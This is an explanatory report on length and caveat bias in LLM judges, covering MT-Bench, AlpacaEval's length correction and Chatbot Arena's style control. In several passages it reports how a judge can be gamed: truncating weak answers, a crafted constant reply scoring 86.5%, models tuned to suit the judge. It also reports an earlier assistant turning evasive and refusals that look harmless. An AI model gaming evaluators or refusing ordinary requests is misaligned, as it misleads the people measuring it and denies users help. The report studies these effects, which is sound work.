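# Do language-model judges reward long, hedged and caveated answers?

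## How language models grade answers, and what counts as a bias

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, compare or classify answers that other models have written. This practice is now common enough to have official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, suggests using LLM judges for questions whose answers no program can check, and tells testers to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

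Developers use these judges mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Chatbots get open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a travel post or explaining inflation to a child. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had six chatbots answer them. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then judged pairs of answers. When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Such agreement made LLM judges respectable, but it does not rule out a bias, because people may share it.

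### Pairs, single grades and win rates

In pairwise judging, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and grades it, say from 1 to 10. The pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues used lists "level of detail" among the things to reward, and a few lines later instructs the judge not to let length influence the verdict. This is awkward because the judge has to credit detail while ignoring the length it adds. Their pointwise prompt also lists level of detail but has no instruction about length.

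How much surface wording sways a judge depends on whether it compares two answers (pairwise) or grades each one separately (pointwise). In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers, had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and then had four judges evaluate the pairs again. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and pointwise ones in about 9%, and the figures for wordiness alone were almost the same. A second experiment used pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, as checked by a program, so the right verdict was a tie. Pointwise grades were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, whereas pairwise judging produced a tie in only 2% to 7%. However, pointwise grading is more vulnerable to answers designed to fool the grader, according to *Improving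 LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

Developers usually summarize pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer to a rival's. The order in which two answers appear can sway a judge. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Suppose models A and B answer the same ten questions, and the judge therefore sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order. A wins in both orders on six questions, B wins in both on two, and the verdict depends on the order for the remaining two, which count as ties. If a tie is worth half a win, A's win rate is (6 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 70%. Without the ties, it is 6 / 8 = 75%.

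Now suppose that two of A's six wins came only from length, and that B had the better answer both times. The correct tally is four wins, four losses and two ties, which makes 50%. Two bad verdicts in ten were enough to make a model look clearly better than its equal. (Length control, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would have been at equal lengths, is an attempt to undo this.)

### Two scales and the alignment tax

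Developers often grade an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because an answer can have one quality without the other. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate human judgments of each. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a chatbot for ordinary help and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers then trained preference models, which predict the choice a person would make, and found that a model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Results would have been near chance if the two qualities were unrelated, so the lower scores show that they conflicted.

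Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Constitutional AI*, an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" and is therefore harmless but completely useless. They also explain that Anthropic's earlier assistant had become so evasive because human workers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The preference for safe-sounding answers therefore predates LLM judges and is not unique to them.

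A helpfulness judge is an LLM judge told to grade only how useful an answer is, and a harmlessness judge grades only how safe it is. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) has a typical pair of prompts. For helpfulness, the judge rates how well the answer fulfils the request, considering its accuracy and completeness. For safety, the judge must look at the content and disregard anything the answer claims about its own safety, as a precaution against the kind of wording this report examines.

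Separate scores make it possible to ask what safety costs. The alignment tax is the loss of general ability that comes with safety training, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a simple difference:

tax = (general score before safety training) − (general score after it)

A model that scores 70 before alignment training and 66 after has a tax of 4 points. If it scores 72 after, the tax is −2, which Bai, Jones and colleagues called an "alignment bonus". In their experiments the tax was severe for small models, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) held steady or improved. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its tax is low.

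A joint gain is a reported improvement in both helpfulness and harmlessness. How strongly it counts against a safety tax, meaning a loss of other abilities when a model is made safer, depends on how those abilities are scored. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines a "safety tax" on reasoning so that no drop in the score means no tax. Padding and polite warnings cannot raise a score that measures the share of maths problems a model solves, but they might raise a helpfulness judge's mark.

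Safety and helpfulness scores do not always rise together, however. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they moved in opposite directions across all its training set-ups (R² = 0.77, meaning that a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation). Training for both at once moved the model to another point on the same downward line. If judge bias raised both scores whenever a model was trained for safety, both should have risen in this experiment. But the models were agents that act through software tools, and wording probably matters less in such tasks than in conversation.

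### One question, five answers

"Long, hedged and caveated" runs several things together. Take the question of whether an adult can use ibuprofen and paracetamol at the same time, and five possible answers:

- Plain: "Yes. Most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together if they keep to the dose on each packet."
- Padded: "Yes. Most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together if they keep to the dose on each packet. In other words, an adult who stays within the packet dose of both medicines can usually take the two at the same time."
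- Hedged: "I think so. Most adults can probably take ibuprofen and paracetamol together if they keep to the dose on each packet."
- With a disclaimer: "Yes. Most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together if they keep to the dose on each packet. I am not a doctor, so please check with a pharmacist before you take any medicine."
- Refused: "I can't advise on combining medicines, because a mistake could harm you."

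The padded answer has 41 words, compared with 18 in the plain one, but adds no facts. The hedge adds three words and lowers the stated certainty. The disclaimer adds a warning to a complete answer without changing the claim's stated certainty. The refusal is the shortest of the five answers and contains no information about the medicines.

A judge that scored only on length would rank the padded answer first and the refusal last. One that rewarded any sign of caution might rank the refusal first and score the padded and plain answers the same. A judge that treated confidence as a sign of competence would mark the hedged answer down, however it scored the others. The disclaimer adds both caution and 16 extra words, so a high score for that answer would not show which of the two the judge had rewarded. Apologies are also hard to interpret, because an answer can open with a sentence such as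 "I'm sorry, I cannot respond to this" and then respond in full.

Some of these differences also deserve a different mark. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) say an assistant should answer as concisely as it can, express as much uncertainty as it has, and give sensitive advice with modesty and care. By these standards, padding makes an answer worse, a hedge is right only when the model is unsure, and a disclaimer can improve sensitive advice. For example, a user told to ask a pharmacist about ibuprofen might mention a stomach ulcer that makes the drug risky for them. A judge grading harmlessness may therefore be right to prefer the answer with the disclaimer.

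### When a preference is a bias

A bias, then, is a change of verdict that the content does not justify. Tripathi and colleagues put this formally. Let *x* be the question, *y* an answer, *p* the criterion that the judge has instructions to apply, and *y_f* the same answer with some feature *f* added. Write *R* for the judge's verdict and *p(y)* for the answer's true standing on the criterion. The judge is biased when

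R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p) although p(y) = p(y_f).

The main difficulty in testing for a bias is editing an answer so that it stays exactly as good under the grading criterion. The same disclaimer can be relevant under one criterion and irrelevant under another. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to twelve biases, including verbosity. A model edits an answer while trying to keep its correctness and meaning, and the researchers check whether the verdict changes.

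Bias toward length is hard to establish because longer answers often do contain more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of an answer into "desirability", which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes that paper as finding that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If that is right, the fact that judges usually pick the longer answer is weak evidence of bias.

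In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap shrank to about one word and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Verbosity bias may explain only part of this 17-point drop, because cutting a dozen words from a summary may also remove a fact, and the experiment did not measure how much of the drop was due to lost content.

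Researchers can separate length bias from a preference for better answers in two ways. If they already know which answer in each pair is better, they can compare the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) does. If the judge is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, its length bias is 20 percentage points. Researchers can also add words that carry no information to an answer and check whether the judge rates it higher.

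The term "verbosity bias" for LLM judges comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who defined it as a judge's preference for the longer answer even when a shorter one is clearer, better or more accurate. For their "repetitive list" test, they picked 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it rated the lengthened answer better.

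| Judge | Failures out of 23 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 8.7% |

One of the 23 answers explained how cells turn DNA into RNA and RNA into protein. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 praised the version that gave its list twice as more detailed, while GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy and chose the shorter version. The judges reliably declared a tie when the two answers were exactly the same, so confusion about near-identical texts was not the cause.

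The result is clear for the two weaker judges but less precise for GPT-4, whose two failures in 23 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. It also shows that verbosity bias varies by judge and is not inherent in the method. Studies of newer judges disagree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in any of the 21 judges it examined, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a preference for length in most of its judges. Zheng and colleagues' test covered only one crude kind of padding, included no hedges, disclaimers or refusals, and had the judges grade general quality. They wrote that their study largely neglected safety.

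### The claim in parts

The worry about joint gains goes well beyond what that test could support. It is that LLM judges give long, hedged and caveated answers higher marks for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so safety training can appear to improve both when it has changed only the wording. For this to be true, four things have to hold.

1. Judges prefer the longer of two answers with the same content, and they do so when they grade safety as well as when they grade usefulness.
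2. Hedges, disclaimers, apology openings and refusals raise an answer's mark too. Each needs its own test, because a judge that rewards disclaimers may still punish hedges.
3. The same feature raises both marks. One that lifts the safety score and lowers the helpfulness score produces a trade-off, which is the opposite of a joint gain. There is some reason for doubt here: *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that scoring models trained for harmlessness were better than those trained for helpfulness at marking down answers that only look helpful.
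4. Safety training really does add the feature in question, and the bias is large enough to account for the gains that developers report.

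## How AlpacaEval corrects win rates for answer length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well chatbots follow instructions. Researchers at Stanford University released it in 2023, and in March 2024 they began correcting its win rates for answer length. This correction is directly relevant to whether judges reward length itself.

### The benchmark in 2024

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions from five older test sets, such as "How did US states get their names?". The model under test answers each one, and an LLM judge compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model. From January 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was both baseline and judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and names the better one in a single token (a word or piece of a word). The software uses the probability of each choice, so a verdict can be 0.7 rather than a full win. The win rate is the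 average of these 805 numbers, as a percentage. According to its documentation, a run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

The same documentation shows that a judge can consider style as well as content. For the question about US states, a version of the judge that explains its choices preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer to an older GPT-4's. Its explanation cited the wider range of examples and the bold headings as strengths.

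*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benchmark at first had no correction for length because people, like the GPT-4 judge, preferred longer answers. When one answer was clearly longer, crowd workers chose it 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge 68% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of human graders in 62% of cases, almost as often as a single human grader did (66%). The developers suspected that this came partly from how they had collected the human verdicts. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, model builders could also exploit the judge's preference for length to improve their ranking.

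To test how easily a request for shorter or longer answers could change a model's win rate, Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to its prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50.0% by definition. It scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to answer "with as much detail as possible". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, well above the 15.8% that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored by default.

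Although these swings do not prove a bias, they make the leaderboard hard to interpret, because one sentence in a prompt can affect a win rate more than the choice of model does.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues estimate the win rate at equal lengths with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a sum of influences into a probability. They fit it to the judge's verdicts. For a model *m*, the baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

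P = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

where logistic(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 1 gives 73% and a sum of −1 gives 27%.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of the model over the baseline. It is the same for every instruction.

In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh flattens large values, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. It gives 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which measures how strongly the verdict depends on length.

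The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. The difficulty of instruction *x* is γ_x, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison. This term does not involve length, but it makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model does not change existing scores. With 128 models, they estimate 1,189 coefficients from about 103,000 verdicts.

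The correction itself is simple. If the two answers are equally long, Δ is zero and so is the length term. The length-controlled win rate is therefore the average over all instructions of what remains:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The corrected score can still be read as a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if model A scores 40% against model B, then B scores 60% against A.

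### A worked example

Suppose that a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1.0. On one instruction the instruction term is 0.2, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The sum is

−0.4 + 1.0 × 0.76 + 0.2 = 0.56

and logistic(0.56) is 64%, so the judge will probably prefer the model's answer. Without the length term the sum is −0.2, which gives 45%. At equal lengths the model would be slightly more likely to lose.

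The correction can also raise the estimated chance of winning. If the model's answer had been one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the sum would have been −0.96 and the chance of winning 28%. The corrected figure would again be 45%.

Suppose the instruction term for a second instruction is −0.6. Without the length term, the sum is −1.0, which gives 27%. If the test had only these two instructions, the length-controlled win rate would be (45 + 27) / 2 = 36%. This is a prediction, since nobody rewrites the answers to equal length and has the judge compare them again.

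### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the same prompting experiment. The table shows each model's lowest and highest win rates across the concise, default and detailed prompts, and the difference between them in percentage points.

| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Raw spread | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Length-controlled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
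| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |

The spread for GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost vanished. The spreads for the other models changed much less. Claude 2.1's fell from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Relative to the size of the scores, the variation fell from about 25% to 10% on average. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

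The corrected ranking was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak, since its p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" because its voters may also respond to surface features. Arena later introduced its own style correction.

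Models with short answers gained most from the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Mistral Large climbed ten places and Claude 3 Opus five. Three open models, with answers of about 2,200 to 2,600 characters, each dropped eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained on human or AI preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, trained them to suit the judge.

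### Guarding against truncated answers

Developers can exploit a correction that helps short answers. Suppose a developer cuts a model's weak answers down to a few characters and keeps in full only those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. The judge rejects the shortened answers, so the raw win rate collapses. But because the short answers are the ones that lose, a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well at equal lengths.

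When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. They therefore added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ during fitting, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length. This cut the corrected win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that didn't use the trick. The corrected rate is still more than triple the raw one, but GPT-4's complete answers score higher, with a corrected win rate of at least 30%.

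Other corrections had different weaknesses. One computes separate win rates for the instructions on which the model wrote more than the baseline and those on which it wrote less, and averages the two. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It resisted truncation better than the regression, with a gain of only 3.6 points, but its results no longer have the properties of a win rate. (Some health benchmarks simply subtract points for length.)

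### Does the correction remove information too?

A correction for length may also penalise longer answers for the extra information in them. AlpacaEval's developers wrote on its *Leaderboard* page that it was unclear whether wordier answers were more useful in practice. The regression cannot show whether they are, because it learns φ from the instructions on which a model happened to write more or less than the baseline. If the model's longer answers contain more useful information, φ includes the value of that information, and the correction removes it.

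*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* develops this objection with the idea of "information mass". It measures information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable a text is once the question is known, so repetition adds nothing. GPT-4 Turbo was again the judge. When the researchers pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, its win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Answers full of unrelated detail also lost, as did concise ones, while answers to a prompt for thorough coverage won. This judge did not reward length without content, much as GPT-4 mostly did not favor the repeated lists in Zheng and colleagues' test.

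The paper's alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the reference answer instead of correcting the score afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo wrote reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The judge therefore compares a 300-word answer with a reference of 200–400 words. To check the method, 25 people who work with language models judged three kinds of GPT-4 answer: concise, detailed, and "enhanced", for which the prompt asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. All figures are win rates in per cent.

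| Answers | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The 24-point gap between 10.8% and 35.2%, which the paper treats as a failure of length control, comes from an unfair comparison. The human voters were comparing short answers with long ones, while the corrected score estimates the result at equal lengths. Human votes with length-matched references are a better yardstick, and they reduce the gap for concise answers to under six points. The gap is about two points for detailed answers and more than nine for enhanced answers. People still preferred the enhanced answers 59% of the time at similar lengths, but the correction removed their advantage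 entirely. The paper's objection therefore holds best for answers that are both long and good.

The correction also seems unreliable at extreme lengths. GPT-4's answers of about 700 words had a raw win rate of 71.2% and a corrected one of 54.3%. At about 910 words, the raw rate fell only to 67.0%, but the corrected one fell to 36.2%. The baseline's answers average only 364 words, so the regression probably had few pairs of similar length to predict from. The longest answers may also be somewhat worse, as the paper suggests.

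Matched references are imperfect too, because they depend on GPT-4, which is also the judge, to stretch or shorten answers without making them better or worse. Still, they help estimate how much length can inflate the apparent benefit of training. The researchers tested models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the largest model's answers from 184 words to 267 and raised its win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points with matched references. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Length thus accounted for roughly a sixth to a third of the gain, although points gained against different references are only roughly comparable.

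### Changing the corrected score with word limits

Another objection is that many questions have no single right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. At the best length, it matched Mistral Medium, a stronger competitor, without further training.

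So a developer can still gain several points by choosing the right length. But six points is much less than the 41 points by which a prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw score. Part of the six-point difference may also reflect real quality, since a tight length limit forces a model to omit things.

The paper's own solution is to put a word limit in every instruction. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer that exceeds it loses automatically. Padding can therefore make an answer lose, but the test also measures how well models obey a word limit. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version broke the limit 49% of the time and won only 29% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B won 39%. On ordinary AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo ranked higher, with a length-corrected win rate of 55% to Llama 3 70B's 34%.

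*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* uses 304 prompts that a short answer fully satisfies, such as a question about the capital of Australia, and counts the characters each model adds beyond that answer. This measures padding without a judge, but it would not work for a travel post or an essay, which has no clear right length.

### No term for disclaimers or hedges

The formula corrects only for length. A hedge as short as the one in the ibuprofen example barely changes the length term, however much it may sway the judge's preference for or against the answer. The length term may offset the effect of a disclaimer's extra words, but not the effect of the warning itself. If a model hedges or adds a warning in nearly every answer, the regression will include the effect in the model term, so it will look like part of the model's quality.

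Dubois and colleagues note that researchers can use the same method to correct for other biases by adding a term for each. For disclaimers, the term could be κ · (d_m − d_b), where *d* is 1 for an answer with a disclaimer and 0 for one without, and κ is the strength of the judge's reaction. This term is zero when both answers have a disclaimer or neither does, just as the length term is zero when the answers are equally long. The official score has no disclaimer term. Even with one, the regression could not separate a judge's bias from a sound preference for a useful warning.

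AlpacaEval does not evaluate safety either, as its documentation stresses. A corrected score can therefore show whether length inflated a model's apparent helpfulness, but not whether length would influence a judge rating harmlessness.

Length control also does not protect against deliberate attacks on the judge. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program gave the same specially crafted reply to every instruction and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

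### Use in 2026

Researchers still used AlpacaEval in late 2026, mainly to compare training methods on small open models. They were already using it this way in 2024, when Zhao, Winata and colleagues reported in *RainbowPO* that their method had raised Llama 3 8B's corrected score from 22.9% to 51.7%. AlpacaEval no longer tracks the strongest chatbots. Its latest official leaderboard dates from December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?* by the software vendor Klu.

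*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) use the corrected win rate as their main measure, and *LSC-DPO* explains that preference training can make answers longer. The correction can change which method looks best. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compiled results for Llama 3 8B in which ordinary DPO and a variant called SimPO have almost the same raw win rate, 47.5% and 47.4%. DPO's answers are longer, and after correction SimPO leads by 51.9% to 48.2%. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), the method with the longest answers had the largest gap between raw and corrected scores, 4.6 points.

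The name "AlpacaEval" now covers several tests, however. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the original judge among the models withdrawn in 2026 and gives two shutdown dates, 26 March and 23 October. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both judge and baseline. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the same 805 instructions but reports the raw win rate, with no statistical correction. It instead tells the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer.

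Scores from these versions are not comparable. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same five models. All three ranked the models in the same order, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The 0.98 correlation with Arena was measured with the original judge and baseline.

Changing the benchmark and judge can reverse a result. *LSC-DPO* reports a retest of the models from the original SimPO study on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an LLM judge, using judges that were still available. Every preference-trained model scored lower than the model its training started from, although the same training had appeared to help on AlpacaEval.

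## How Chatbot Arena separates style from substance in human votes

Chatbot Arena's voters are people, so their votes show how much humans themselves prefer long answers. Visitors to the website compare answers from two anonymous models and learn the models' names only after voting. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), calls each comparison a "battle". Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

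Voters decide for themselves what makes an answer better. LMArena said in 2025 that voters are unpaid, judge answers to their own questions, and can also declare a tie or reject both answers. A vote is therefore one overall preference, with no separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The regression and its style terms

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline, but in Arena each model meets many different rivals. To turn these battles into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives every chatbot a single strength, β, and the probability that model A beats model B is

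P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

Two equally strong models each win half of their battles against each other, and a model that leads by 0.2 in strength wins 55%. For each battle, the software records the winner and codes the model on the left as +1, the one on the right as −1 and all others as 0. It then finds the strengths that make the votes most probable. Arena's *FAQ* compares the result to the Elo ratings of chess players.

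LMSYS, the academic group that ran the site at the time, introduced style control in August 2024 in *Does style matter?*. It added four terms to the same regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic[ (β_A − β_B) + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄ ]

The four Zs compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to one of these features. The β values from this larger regression are the style-controlled scores, which estimate how the models would do if their answers matched in length and formatting.

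For each feature, the difference between the answers is a proportion of their total:

Z = normalise[ (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B) ]

If two answers have 500 and 520 tokens, the difference is 20 and the total is 1,020, so the ratio is about 0.02. If they have 20 and 40 tokens, the difference is still 20 but the total is 60, so the ratio is about 0.33. The second pair therefore counts as about 17 times as unequal as the first, which fits how a reader would see them. AlpacaEval's formula starts from the plain difference in length, so it would treat the two pairs alike. The last step in Chatbot Arena's formula, "normalise", puts all four features on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

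AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena fits one for all models. For the same difference in length, Arena therefore takes as much credit from a model whose extra words are useful as from one that pads its answers.

Suppose that model A is stronger than model B by 0.2, but B's answer is longer by one unit on the normalised scale and the formatting is equal. With the length coefficient that LMSYS found, 0.249, the sum is 0.2 − 0.249 = −0.049. A would then have a 49% chance of winning, compared with 55% if the answers were equally long.

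### What LMSYS found in August 2024

LMSYS ran the regression with all four style terms, with the formatting terms alone and with length alone.

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length was the strongest style factor, with a coefficient eight times that of lists. Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while a one-unit advantage in lists raises it to 51%.

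The middle row shows how easily such a regression can attribute an effect to the wrong feature. Without a length term, the coefficient for lists more than triples. Long answers presumably tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. The length coefficient can likewise include the effect of any feature that is more common in long answers and has no term of its own, such as a fuller explanation or a warning at the end.

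The correction changed the ranking noticeably. The table shows the five models whose changes in rank LMSYS highlighted. "Hard prompts" is a category of more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
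| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small and cheap models, fell behind most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place on hard prompts. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose "substantially", but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. Its gain was larger in a copy of the leaderboard from early April 2025 on Hugging Face, where the two listed versions of the model rank 38th and 40th without style control and both rank 27th with it.

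Some models move further in the same copy. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at length before answering rises from 18th to 6th, and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B drops from 37th to 57th. But ranks can exaggerate such changes because many models have almost the same score. In the 2024 ranking, five models shared sixth place before the correction, so a small change in score could move one of them several places.

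A feature with a large coefficient does not always change a model's rank much, because the change depends on how much the model's answers differ from its rivals' in that feature as well as on how much voters care about it. Claude 3 Opus climbed only from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone, so the model probably lost more votes for plain formatting than for brevity.

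Correcting the GPT-4 judge's verdicts for length brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, which was not yet corrected for style. If Arena's voters had given length as much weight as GPT-4 did, the correction should have made the rankings agree less. GPT-4 may therefore have preferred longer answers more strongly than the voters did, although the change in agreement was of borderline statistical significance and the two tests use different questions.

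### Emoji and tone

By 2025, chatbots had become noticeably more enthusiastic, and the site's researchers suspected that this also won votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. People still cast the votes, but a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely cheerful).

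LMArena fitted the regression twice, with and without the older style terms.

| Feature | All style terms | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
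| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

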